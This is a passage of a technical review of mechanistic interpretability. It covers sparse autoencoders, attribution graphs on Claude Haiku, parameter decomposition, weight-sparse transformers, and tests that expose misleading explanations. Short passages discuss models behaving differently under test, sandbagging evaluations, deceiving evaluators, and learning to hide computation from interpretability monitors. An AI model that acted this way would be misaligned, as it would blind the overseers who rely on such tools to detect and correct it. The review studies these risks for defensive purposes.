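The latents a researcher finds depend partly on the text used to train the autoencoder. Kissane and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on text formatted as chats had them. Researchers had hoped that autoencoders would reveal a network's basic units of computation, and those units should not depend on the autoencoder's training text.

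Sometimes a dictionary contains a latent that closely matches the concept a researcher wants. One latent tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the official labels of a standard dataset. More often, no small group of latents matches the concept, and it is hard to tell whether the model divides the subject differently, the training text is too narrow, or the dictionary is too small.

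The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders that differ only in these weights often share fewer than half of their latents. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare or context-dependent ones vary. A single autoencoder therefore gives the weakest evidence about the unusual features that often matter most for safety.

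There may be a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that an activation h really is a sum of a few true features:

h = Dz + ε

where the columns of D are the features' directions, z lists their strengths, and ε is a small error. Training can be expected to recover D and z only if the directions overlap little. When they overlap a lot, several sparse combinations can fit the same activation. The activation (3, 1), for example, is 3 times the direction (1, 0) plus 1 times (0, 1). It is also 2.83 times the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) plus 1.41 times (0.71, −0.71). Both descriptions use two latents, and the activation alone does not favour either.

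Features in language models probably overlap a lot. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the model's true features. That advice is sound, but following it means giving up much of the original hope that an ideal dictionary would settle which features a network has.

### The missing foundations

Researchers could judge these faults more easily if they agreed on what a dictionary should find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* does not define a feature and says that satisfactory formal definitions are elusive. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed a working definition: a feature is a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and affects how the model expresses it. This definition allows for circles and curved surfaces as well as directions.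 However, it relies on the term "concept", which they define as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge". Both "San Francisco" and a particular aspect of the city could qualify, so the definition does not determine whether one latent or eleven is the right number.

The same uncertainty affects circuits. Researchers choose different kinds of nodes, and a circuit may describe either how a model performs a task across a set of prompts, like the one for indirect objects, or how it answers a single prompt. Two researchers can therefore report a circuit for the same behaviour and mean quite different things.

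Sharkey and colleagues see a larger gap behind these definitions. Mechanistic interpretability aims to find the parts that let a network handle inputs it has never seen, but there is no theory of what those parts should be. Several theories of why networks generalise are based on how networks behave as their layers become infinitely wide, on a bias toward simple solutions, or, in singular learning theory, on the geometry of the loss around the trained weights. None has yet supplied mathematical objects that researchers can readily use to divide a network. Even superposition could turn out to be a useful picture that is not literally true.

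In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that theory can fill some of this gap. They call this theory *learning mechanics* because it would predict how training changes a network's weights, as mechanics predicts how forces move objects. Researchers know a network's architecture, training data, objective and update rule, and can measure every weight and activation during training, so the difficulty lies in predicting how these interact.

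The case rests partly on results that developers already use. For example, the best *learning rate*, which controls the size of each update to the weights, normally changes as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network so that the best rate stays almost constant. Developers can then tune the rate on a small, cheap model and use it for a large one.

Simon and colleagues see two ways to help interpretability. The first is to state its working assumptions precisely and derive when they hold. These assumptions are that features are linear directions, that circuits occupy particular parts of a network, that each circuit matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. The second is to explain why training produces particular mechanisms, much as evolution explains why organisms have the organs they do. Small examples already exist,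 such as McCracken and colleagues' theory of modular addition, which predicted roughly how many frequencies a network would need.

However, the theory's successes mostly concern averages over a whole network, such as its loss, and Simon and colleagues accept that functions with a human meaning are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats, for example. A theory might therefore explain when networks store features as directions, but not what any direction means. That would still help researchers choose a decomposition method.

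Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature among ten open directions that they expect theory to resolve within a decade. Sceptics point out that researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that many of the regularities that need explaining emerged only recently, from large models, and that other major sciences also took decades to develop. This is a good reason to keep looking, but theory does not yet provide a formal definition of a feature, which is the part interpretability needs most.

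### Monitoring, editing, prediction and discovery

How complete an explanation must be depends on its purpose, and monitoring may need the least complete. A model might behave well because it recognises a test, and its activations could reveal this when its answers do not. Researchers may struggle to separate features that detect deception from mechanisms that cause it, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that a monitor that responds to both would still catch the dangerous cases. More ambitiously, a monitor could flag any action that a model takes for unusual reasons, even if nobody can describe those reasons. This requires knowing which mechanisms are active, but dictionaries show only which latents are active.

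Editing requires more precision, because developers want to correct a model's false belief or remove its knowledge of biological weapons without affecting anything else. ROME, a 2022 technique for editing facts in language models, was an early attempt, but later studies found flaws in it. According to the survey, these flaws suggest that researchers had not yet found the right components to edit. The survey also mentions the less hopeful possibility that pieces of knowledge belong to large, overlapping mechanisms. In that case, even a perfect decomposition of the model would not let anyone remove one piece without affecting others.

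The most demanding goal is to predict how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. The strongest version would be to show that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. Researchers would need a complete list of the model's mechanisms and a reliable description of each, so a single unexplained error node could undermine the claim. It might be easier to show that a model has no mechanism related to, say, biological weapons. But most methods explain the choice of only one token, and a model needs many tokens to carry out a plan.

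Researchers have also trained networks on scientific data and then studied them to learn about the world, an approach called *microscope AI*. One team extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and taught them to top grandmasters. Another analysed a network trained on photographs of defendants to find out how facial features affect judges' decisions. A third found previously unknown visual features that predict which proteins immune cells produce. Interpreting such a network requires expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself, and few scientists have all three.

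The survey acknowledges that interpretability had produced few tools that make leading AI systems safer in practice. It also notes that nearly all research had studied only convolutional networks for images and text models similar to BERT or GPT.

### Regulation and a false claim to Parliament

Better explanations could help developers comply with existing laws. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their risks and report serious incidents. Interpretability might reveal whether a model is deliberately underperforming in an evaluation, or which part of an input led to an incident. It might also help people exercise their right under EU data protection law to an explanation of certain automated decisions. In copyright disputes, it could help find works that a model has memorised. These uses are mostly hypothetical, since policies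 on advanced AI rarely specify how to use knowledge of a model's internals.

Exaggerated claims about interpretability have already reached policymakers. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted written evidence to a UK House of Lords committee investigating large language models. The firm acknowledged that advocates of safety guidelines often describe AI models as black boxes, but asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false and say it was used to lobby against regulation.

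The evidence available at the time does not support the firm's position. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 described only the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, and the circuit for indirect objects covered only one task in GPT-2 small. Sharkey and colleagues add that much interpretability research comes from companies, which publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the results. They ask researchers to present modest progress carefully.

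### What had changed by November 2026

Barez and colleagues published a new list of open problems 22 months later. Several of the old ones remain. Researchers cannot explain many behaviours, the most detailed methods require too many resources to use on the largest models, and circuits mostly explain single tokens. The question of how to divide a network has broadened to whether a network has a single correct description. Researchers choose the level at which they describe a circuit, and several accounts may fit the same experiments.

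The problem of new architectures has become more specific. Many current transformers replace each MLP layer with a *mixture of experts*, a set of smaller MLPs from which the model selects a few for each token. Some models have 256 or more experts per layer. If a researcher patches an activation, later layers may select different experts, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the patch from the effect of the switch.

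Priorities also changed. In January 2025, the central problem was to find the right parts, but Barez and colleagues name evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the most pressing problems. Researchers now have many ways to decompose a network, but judge them by measures that cannot be compared. If an autoencoder scores well on reconstruction and a circuit scores well on faithfulness, researchers cannot tell from those scores which gives the better explanation.

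The list no longer includes learning science from models, helping developers train them more efficiently, building better interfaces for users, or the questions about copyright and data protection, although nobody had solved these problems. Barez and colleagues were writing about AI safety, which explains most of the omissions. They discuss some related subjects, such as how mechanisms form during training, elsewhere in their survey.

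Another open question is whether safety requires mechanistic understanding at all. If developers could guarantee good behaviour another way, they might not need to know how a model produces it. Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic understanding to remain indispensable in the near term because behavioural tests miss some failures, but they report no agreement about the longer term. They also point out that someone can understand how a model refuses a request without knowing which requests it should refuse.

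The January 2025 survey discussed using interpretability to catch models that deceive their evaluators. The newer list also adds the concern that models may learn to resist inspection. If developers use interpretability tools to monitor models, or publish how the tools work, a sufficiently capable model might spread a computation over many components or hide it among unrelated ones.

The last major addition concerns *replacement models*, more readable models that researchers build to imitate the original and then study in its place. Two models can give the same output by different methods, so a replacement may have extra circuits or be missing some of the original's. Researchers who found no deception circuit in a replacement would still not know whether the original had one.

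## New ways of dividing a network into parts

Dictionaries of latents do not show how a network computes one representation from another. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried three approaches to this problem. A team at Anthropic built a readable substitute for a model's MLP layers. Another group, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, divided the weights instead of the activations. A team at OpenAI trained new models with so few connections that a person could follow them.

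### A stand-in for the MLP layers

A *transcoder* has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of copying activations it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its latents can therefore replace the layer's neurons. This bypasses the neurons' nonlinear functions, which had kept Elhage and colleagues from tracing paths through MLP layers.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents' activations a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

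a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, plus the sparsity penalty

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ), summed over all latents i

where Wᵢ contains all of latent i's output weights, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, a latent that is already strongly active adds little to the penalty by becoming stronger.

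Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter circuits because each latent can write to many layers. In many models the values in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so early information fades unless later layers amplify it. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, represent each round of amplification separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they gave a path of length seven consisting entirely of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these with latents in the first layer. It also hid a loop in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other, and the original model may use that loop.

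The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time. When the 10-million-latent transcoder replaced every MLP layer of the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

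### From a prompt to a graph

An error rate of one half is too high for studying the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's version as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the divisors that rescale the stream, at their values on that prompt. The output of this *local replacement model* exactly matches the original's on that prompt.

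The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds, so the team can divide the input to each latent into separate contributions. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) adds up every route from the source's output to the target's input, along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. Suppose one latent is active at 4 and has a weight of 0.5 to the target, another is active at 3 with a weight of −0.2, and an error term contributes 0.3. The target's total input is 2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7, and the target is active if this exceeds its threshold.

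Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, then

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

gives each node's influence on every other node along paths of any length. For example, if a Dallas latent supplies 40% of the input to a Texas latent, which supplies 50% of the input to an Austin latent, that path contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The team keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then prunes the edges between them. This removes about nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers label them and group those that play similar roles by hand.

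### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude Haiku 3.5. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could work out the state first. The attribution graph contains a route with an intermediate step:

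1. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas.
2. Latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital.
3. The Texas latents and the capital-naming latents together promote "Austin".

A shortcut that skips Texas runs alongside this route.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing groups of latents in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the latents for "capital" weakened the capital-naming latents and left the Texas latents largely unchanged. When the team inhibited the capital-naming latents, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

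In the most convincing test, the team replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They found latents for California by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then inhibited the Texas latents and activated the California ones on the original prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed larger changes to the activations.

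Some successful interventions are not evidence for a graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, a direct edge between two latents will almost always pass the test, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The informative results are the effects further along the chain and on the final answer. The experimenters also usually had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little.

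### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for "36+59=" contains parallel routes. In one, which estimates the size of the answer, latents for a number near 30 and a number near 59 lead to latents for a sum near 92. In another, which computes the last digit, a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to latents for a sum that ends in 5. Combining these routes gives 95.

The intermediate latents for pairs of digits are there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a latent that reads two numbers directly computes f(a) + g(b), and for any such function

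[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If a latent is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is high, so the latent must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The network first has to detect particular combinations and then merge the results.

When the team suppressed the latents for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. By the same pattern, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separates the last digit from the overall size, but it does not fully predict the answers.

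The team could also check their labels for arithmetic latents by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From ordinary text examples, they had thought the latent for 6 plus 9 detected any sum ending in 5. Similar mistakes would be much harder to notice for a latent about harmful requests, because nobody can run every possible input.

Haiku also seems to plan rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Changing these latents at the line break changed the final word of the next line, but changing them at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

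### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even for these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Frozen attention explains many of the failures. A graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues use the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the matching step by which an induction head finds it. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War showed that the model copied the letter from the option marked as correct, but not how it had determined that 1945 was the right year.

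Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs by attributing attention to pairs of latents, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rarely produced simple circuits, because the computation was spread over many heads.

Error terms cause a different problem because they influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace what had led to the refusal. Unusual inputs like this one matter for safety, but a transcoder is least likely to have learned to reproduce them.

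The graphs also normally leave out latents that stayed inactive, though these can matter. Haiku has latents that promote saying it can't answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents only by comparing questions about known and unknown people.

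### When the replacement works differently

A local replacement model matches the original's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input. Similarly, the tangent line 2x − 1 has the same value and slope as x² at x = 1, but at x = 3 the line gives 5 and the curve gives 9.

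Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to both models and comparing the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). The differences grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. Larger transcoders did slightly worse at matching the direction, although they reproduced the original's activations better.

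A second test was more favourable. The team ablated latents one at a time and compared the effects on other latents with the influences shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, although the team applied each ablation over only a few layers. The graphs therefore show fairly well which latents affect each other. A long chain of steps still needs its own experiment, such as the swap of Texas for California, before anyone should believe that the original model follows it.

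A graph also describes only one prompt. The direct weights between latents in a cross-layer transcoder are the same for every prompt, so researchers would like to use them as a general wiring diagram. But many of the largest weights connect latents that are never active together, because millions of latents share one residual stream. Scaling each weight by how often both latents are active together removes many of these connections, but it also tends to remove real ones through which one latent keeps another inactive.

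Research groups with moderate resources can use the method. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter model, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations have published replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used one transcoder per layer to trace circuits in Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that accepts images as well as text.

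### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids a replacement by dividing the network's own weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a first version called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, or APD. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and writes it as a sum of *components*:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

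*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) trains components to add up to the network's original weights, to be simple, and to be needed only a few at a time. On each input, APD keeps the components with the greatest estimated effect on the output.

APD takes a great deal of computation because every component is as large as the whole network, and it is sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less computation. It divides each weight matrix separately and trains a small network to predict which parts are needed for a given input. It also recovered the known mechanisms of toy models better than APD had. In toy experiments, parameter decomposition has recovered mechanisms that are in superposition or spread over several neurons, heads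 or layers. Researchers have also used it to find the induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial induction task.

The method reached a full, though small, language model in 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text and decomposed it with a version called VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. VPD writes each weight matrix as

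W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ, summed over all subcomponents c

Each *subcomponent* reads one direction, V_c, and writes to one direction, U_c. If V_c = (1, 0) and U_c = (0, 3), an input of (2, 5) has a dot product of 2 with V_c, so the subcomponent outputs 2 × (0, 3) = (0, 6). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition. Δ is whatever the subcomponents don't capture.

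At each token, a second network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a number m that may lie anywhere from g to 1. If g = 1, the subcomponent has to stay as it is. If g = 0, VPD may remove it, weaken it or leave it alone, and the model's output should hardly change. The training objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
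|---|---|
| Random ablation | Changes in the output when m takes random permitted values |
| Adversarial ablation | Changes in the output when a search picks the most harmful permitted values it can find |
| Importance | The total of gᵖ, for a fixed power p, so that each token needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that many tokens need, which may combine separate mechanisms |
| Remainder | The size of Δ |

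The adversarial term is the main advance. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together could wrongly classify both as unimportant. VPD also removes one without the other, which changes the logit by 3 and shows that both matter.

This requirement also discourages splitting. If VPD divided one mechanism into many specialised copies and marked only one as important, the others could switch on during an ablation and spoil the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of latents in comparable transcoders grew almost as fast as the dictionary.

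### What the decomposed model contained

The main decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many responded to recognisable things, such as coordinating conjunctions or forms of the verb "to be". The team tested how easy the subcomponents were to interpret by having a language model pick out an example that did not belong. Once the team had left out cases of very low importance, the subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents.

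VPD also covers attention, which the attribution graphs hold fixed. The model has one head that mostly attends to the previous token, but several others in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behavior to one pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, that extends across the heads, so the head was the wrong unit for analyzing it. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

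Keeping only the subcomponents with any importance at each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The equivalent figure for GPT-4's autoencoder was slightly worse, at 10%, even though it replaced only one layer's activations, but the models are so different that the comparison is rough. VPD also gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the team trained both methods for the same objective.

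The decomposition is not yet robust to harmful ablations. After a 20-step search for the worst combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, and the output was nothing like the original's. Ablating some combinations of subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant can therefore still ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition should survive every attack, since an attacker can exploit random noise in circuits that are not really in use. They have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough.

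### Six parts or a hundred and fifty

Bushnaq and colleagues used the adversarial test to show how misleading a small circuit can be. After "The princess lost", their model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the fewest subcomponents that could make this prediction, removing all the others together, as many circuit searches do. Only six were left, and they had a simple interpretation. Four carried the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and two used the verb to promote a pronoun. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

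But when the search chose which of the other subcomponents to bring back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents could promote "her", but they could not suppress competing predictions from the rest of the model. A circuit search that accounted for such ablations kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" was still 0.443 under the same kind of attack. Like the naive circuit for indirect objects, the small circuit scored well even though much was missing from it.

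The better circuit is much harder to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues traced its two main pathways, which closely match the six-part circuit, and did not try to explain the rest. The circuit's edges measure influence on one prompt, as those in attribution graphs do, and don't describe how the subcomponents combine in the neurons' nonlinear functions. If the circuit for a single pronoun in a 67-million-parameter model has 150 parts, people will need automated help to explain a larger model in this way.

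The decomposition can still be useful without a full explanation. The team picked a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output direction by hand. The edit made the model tend to complete emoticons as surprised faces and had little effect on other text. However, the team had picked an unusually convenient case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

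### Training a network to come apart

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method of analysis. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually during training, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

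The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss while holding everything outside it at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text. Their nodes are individual neurons or channels and their edges are actual weights, a return to the kind of circuit described in *Zoom In*.

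One circuit closes a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

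The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Removing the circuit from the full model badly damages performance on the task, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

The team used a second circuit to predict a failure. To close a nested list, the model has to track how many brackets are open. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. With two open brackets, the average is 0.2 after ten tokens but 0.02 after a hundred, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Unlike a faithfulness score, a correct prediction about new inputs does not depend on the choice of ablation.

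These examples are favourable, because Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity. Explaining each one by hand took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread over nodes that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some evidence beyond hand-picked circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

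A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the model worse. Wider models perform better and have smaller circuits, but the team could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. They expect that weight-sparse models will never match the most capable models.

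They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two at every layer with *bridges*, small learned maps that translate the activations of one model into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

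### Fidelity against scale

| | Attribution graphs | Parameter decomposition | Weight-sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers take apart | A replacement for the MLP layers, one prompt at a time | The model's own weights | A new model |
| Largest model | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 67 million parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Strongest check | Swapping latents in the original gives the predicted answer | The output survives limited searches for harmful ablations | The circuit predicts errors on new inputs |
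| Main cost | Training the transcoder, then many hours of reading graphs | A search for harmful ablations throughout training | 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation |

Only attribution graphs have been used on a commercial model, and they give the weakest assurance that the explanation matches the original model's computation. The princess example is also a reason for some suspicion of their short summaries. The graphs choose nodes by a different rule, but they too keep the parts that most strongly support the model's answer and may drop the many small parts that suppress other answers. They are well suited to suggesting hypotheses that researchers can test in the model itself.

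Parameter decomposition has the best claim to describe the model people use, because its parts add up to that model's weights. It is unknown whether the method will scale to larger models, and Haiku-sized models may need circuits too large for anyone to read. Weight-sparse training gives the clearest explanations, but they apply to a model that nobody would deploy.

As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow subject such as deception or refusal. This would take far less work than explaining everything a leading model does. However, the sparse model would itself be a replacement model, so developers would have to show that it reaches its answers in the same way as the original.

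## How to tell whether an explanation is true

Researchers test an explanation by deriving a prediction from it and checking whether the prediction holds. But false explanations often pass the same tests. A clear pattern in a neuron's strongest activations, a good interpretability score or a successful intervention may each seem to confirm a wrong description. Researchers therefore also need to know how often a test would succeed when there is nothing to find.

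### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early transformer from Google. They then looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and radios out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had only one collection would have found a convincing label for the neuron that failed on the others.

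Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set was chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that strongly activated a neuron and in 14% of the sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction. A readable pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the network.

BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so these sentences differ from one collection to the next. Some patterns carried over between collections. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for 27% of the word–neuron pairs that the team examined in the novels, 23% in the Wikipedia passages, and 7.4% in both. Bolukbasi and colleagues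 recommend testing every label on several datasets. Researchers did a similar test on InceptionV1 when they showed it drawn curves, which did not come from the photographs that had suggested the label.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Interventions test causes, so they might seem immune to this problem. *Subspace patching* is a finer form of activation patching that changes an activation only along one direction, or a few. Let v be a direction of length 1, h the activation on the current input, and h′ the activation on another input. The patched activation is

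h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons h₁, h₂ and h₃ have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

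Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch gets this output by using the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, a route that the network never uses on its own, so the result does not prove that the direction stores the input, although it appears to.

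Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of identifying indirect objects. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect. Here the direction was supposed to carry the order of the two names. They then removed the part of each direction that the next set of weights ignores and patched again:

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
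|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% means that the model no longer favors either name on average. The direction in the residual stream passes the check, but the one in the MLP layer loses most of its effect, and patching the whole layer has no such effect. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the layer's activations don't affect its output, so many misleading directions of this kind are possible.

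Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the search method, which several of them had developed. They interpreted the 4.2% as a failed search, not an illusion. They also objected to using logit differences, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one that accounts for half the difference matters even if it cannot flip the answer alone.

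Wu and colleagues also argued that the check rejects good directions. In the toy network, h₃ is the direction that really carries the input. When they removed the part of h₃ that does not affect the output, the same patch gave 1.8 instead of 5. However, they left the remaining vector shorter than length 1, which the patching formula requires. Restoring its length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two here, which supports their doubts about it, but for a different reason than the one they gave.

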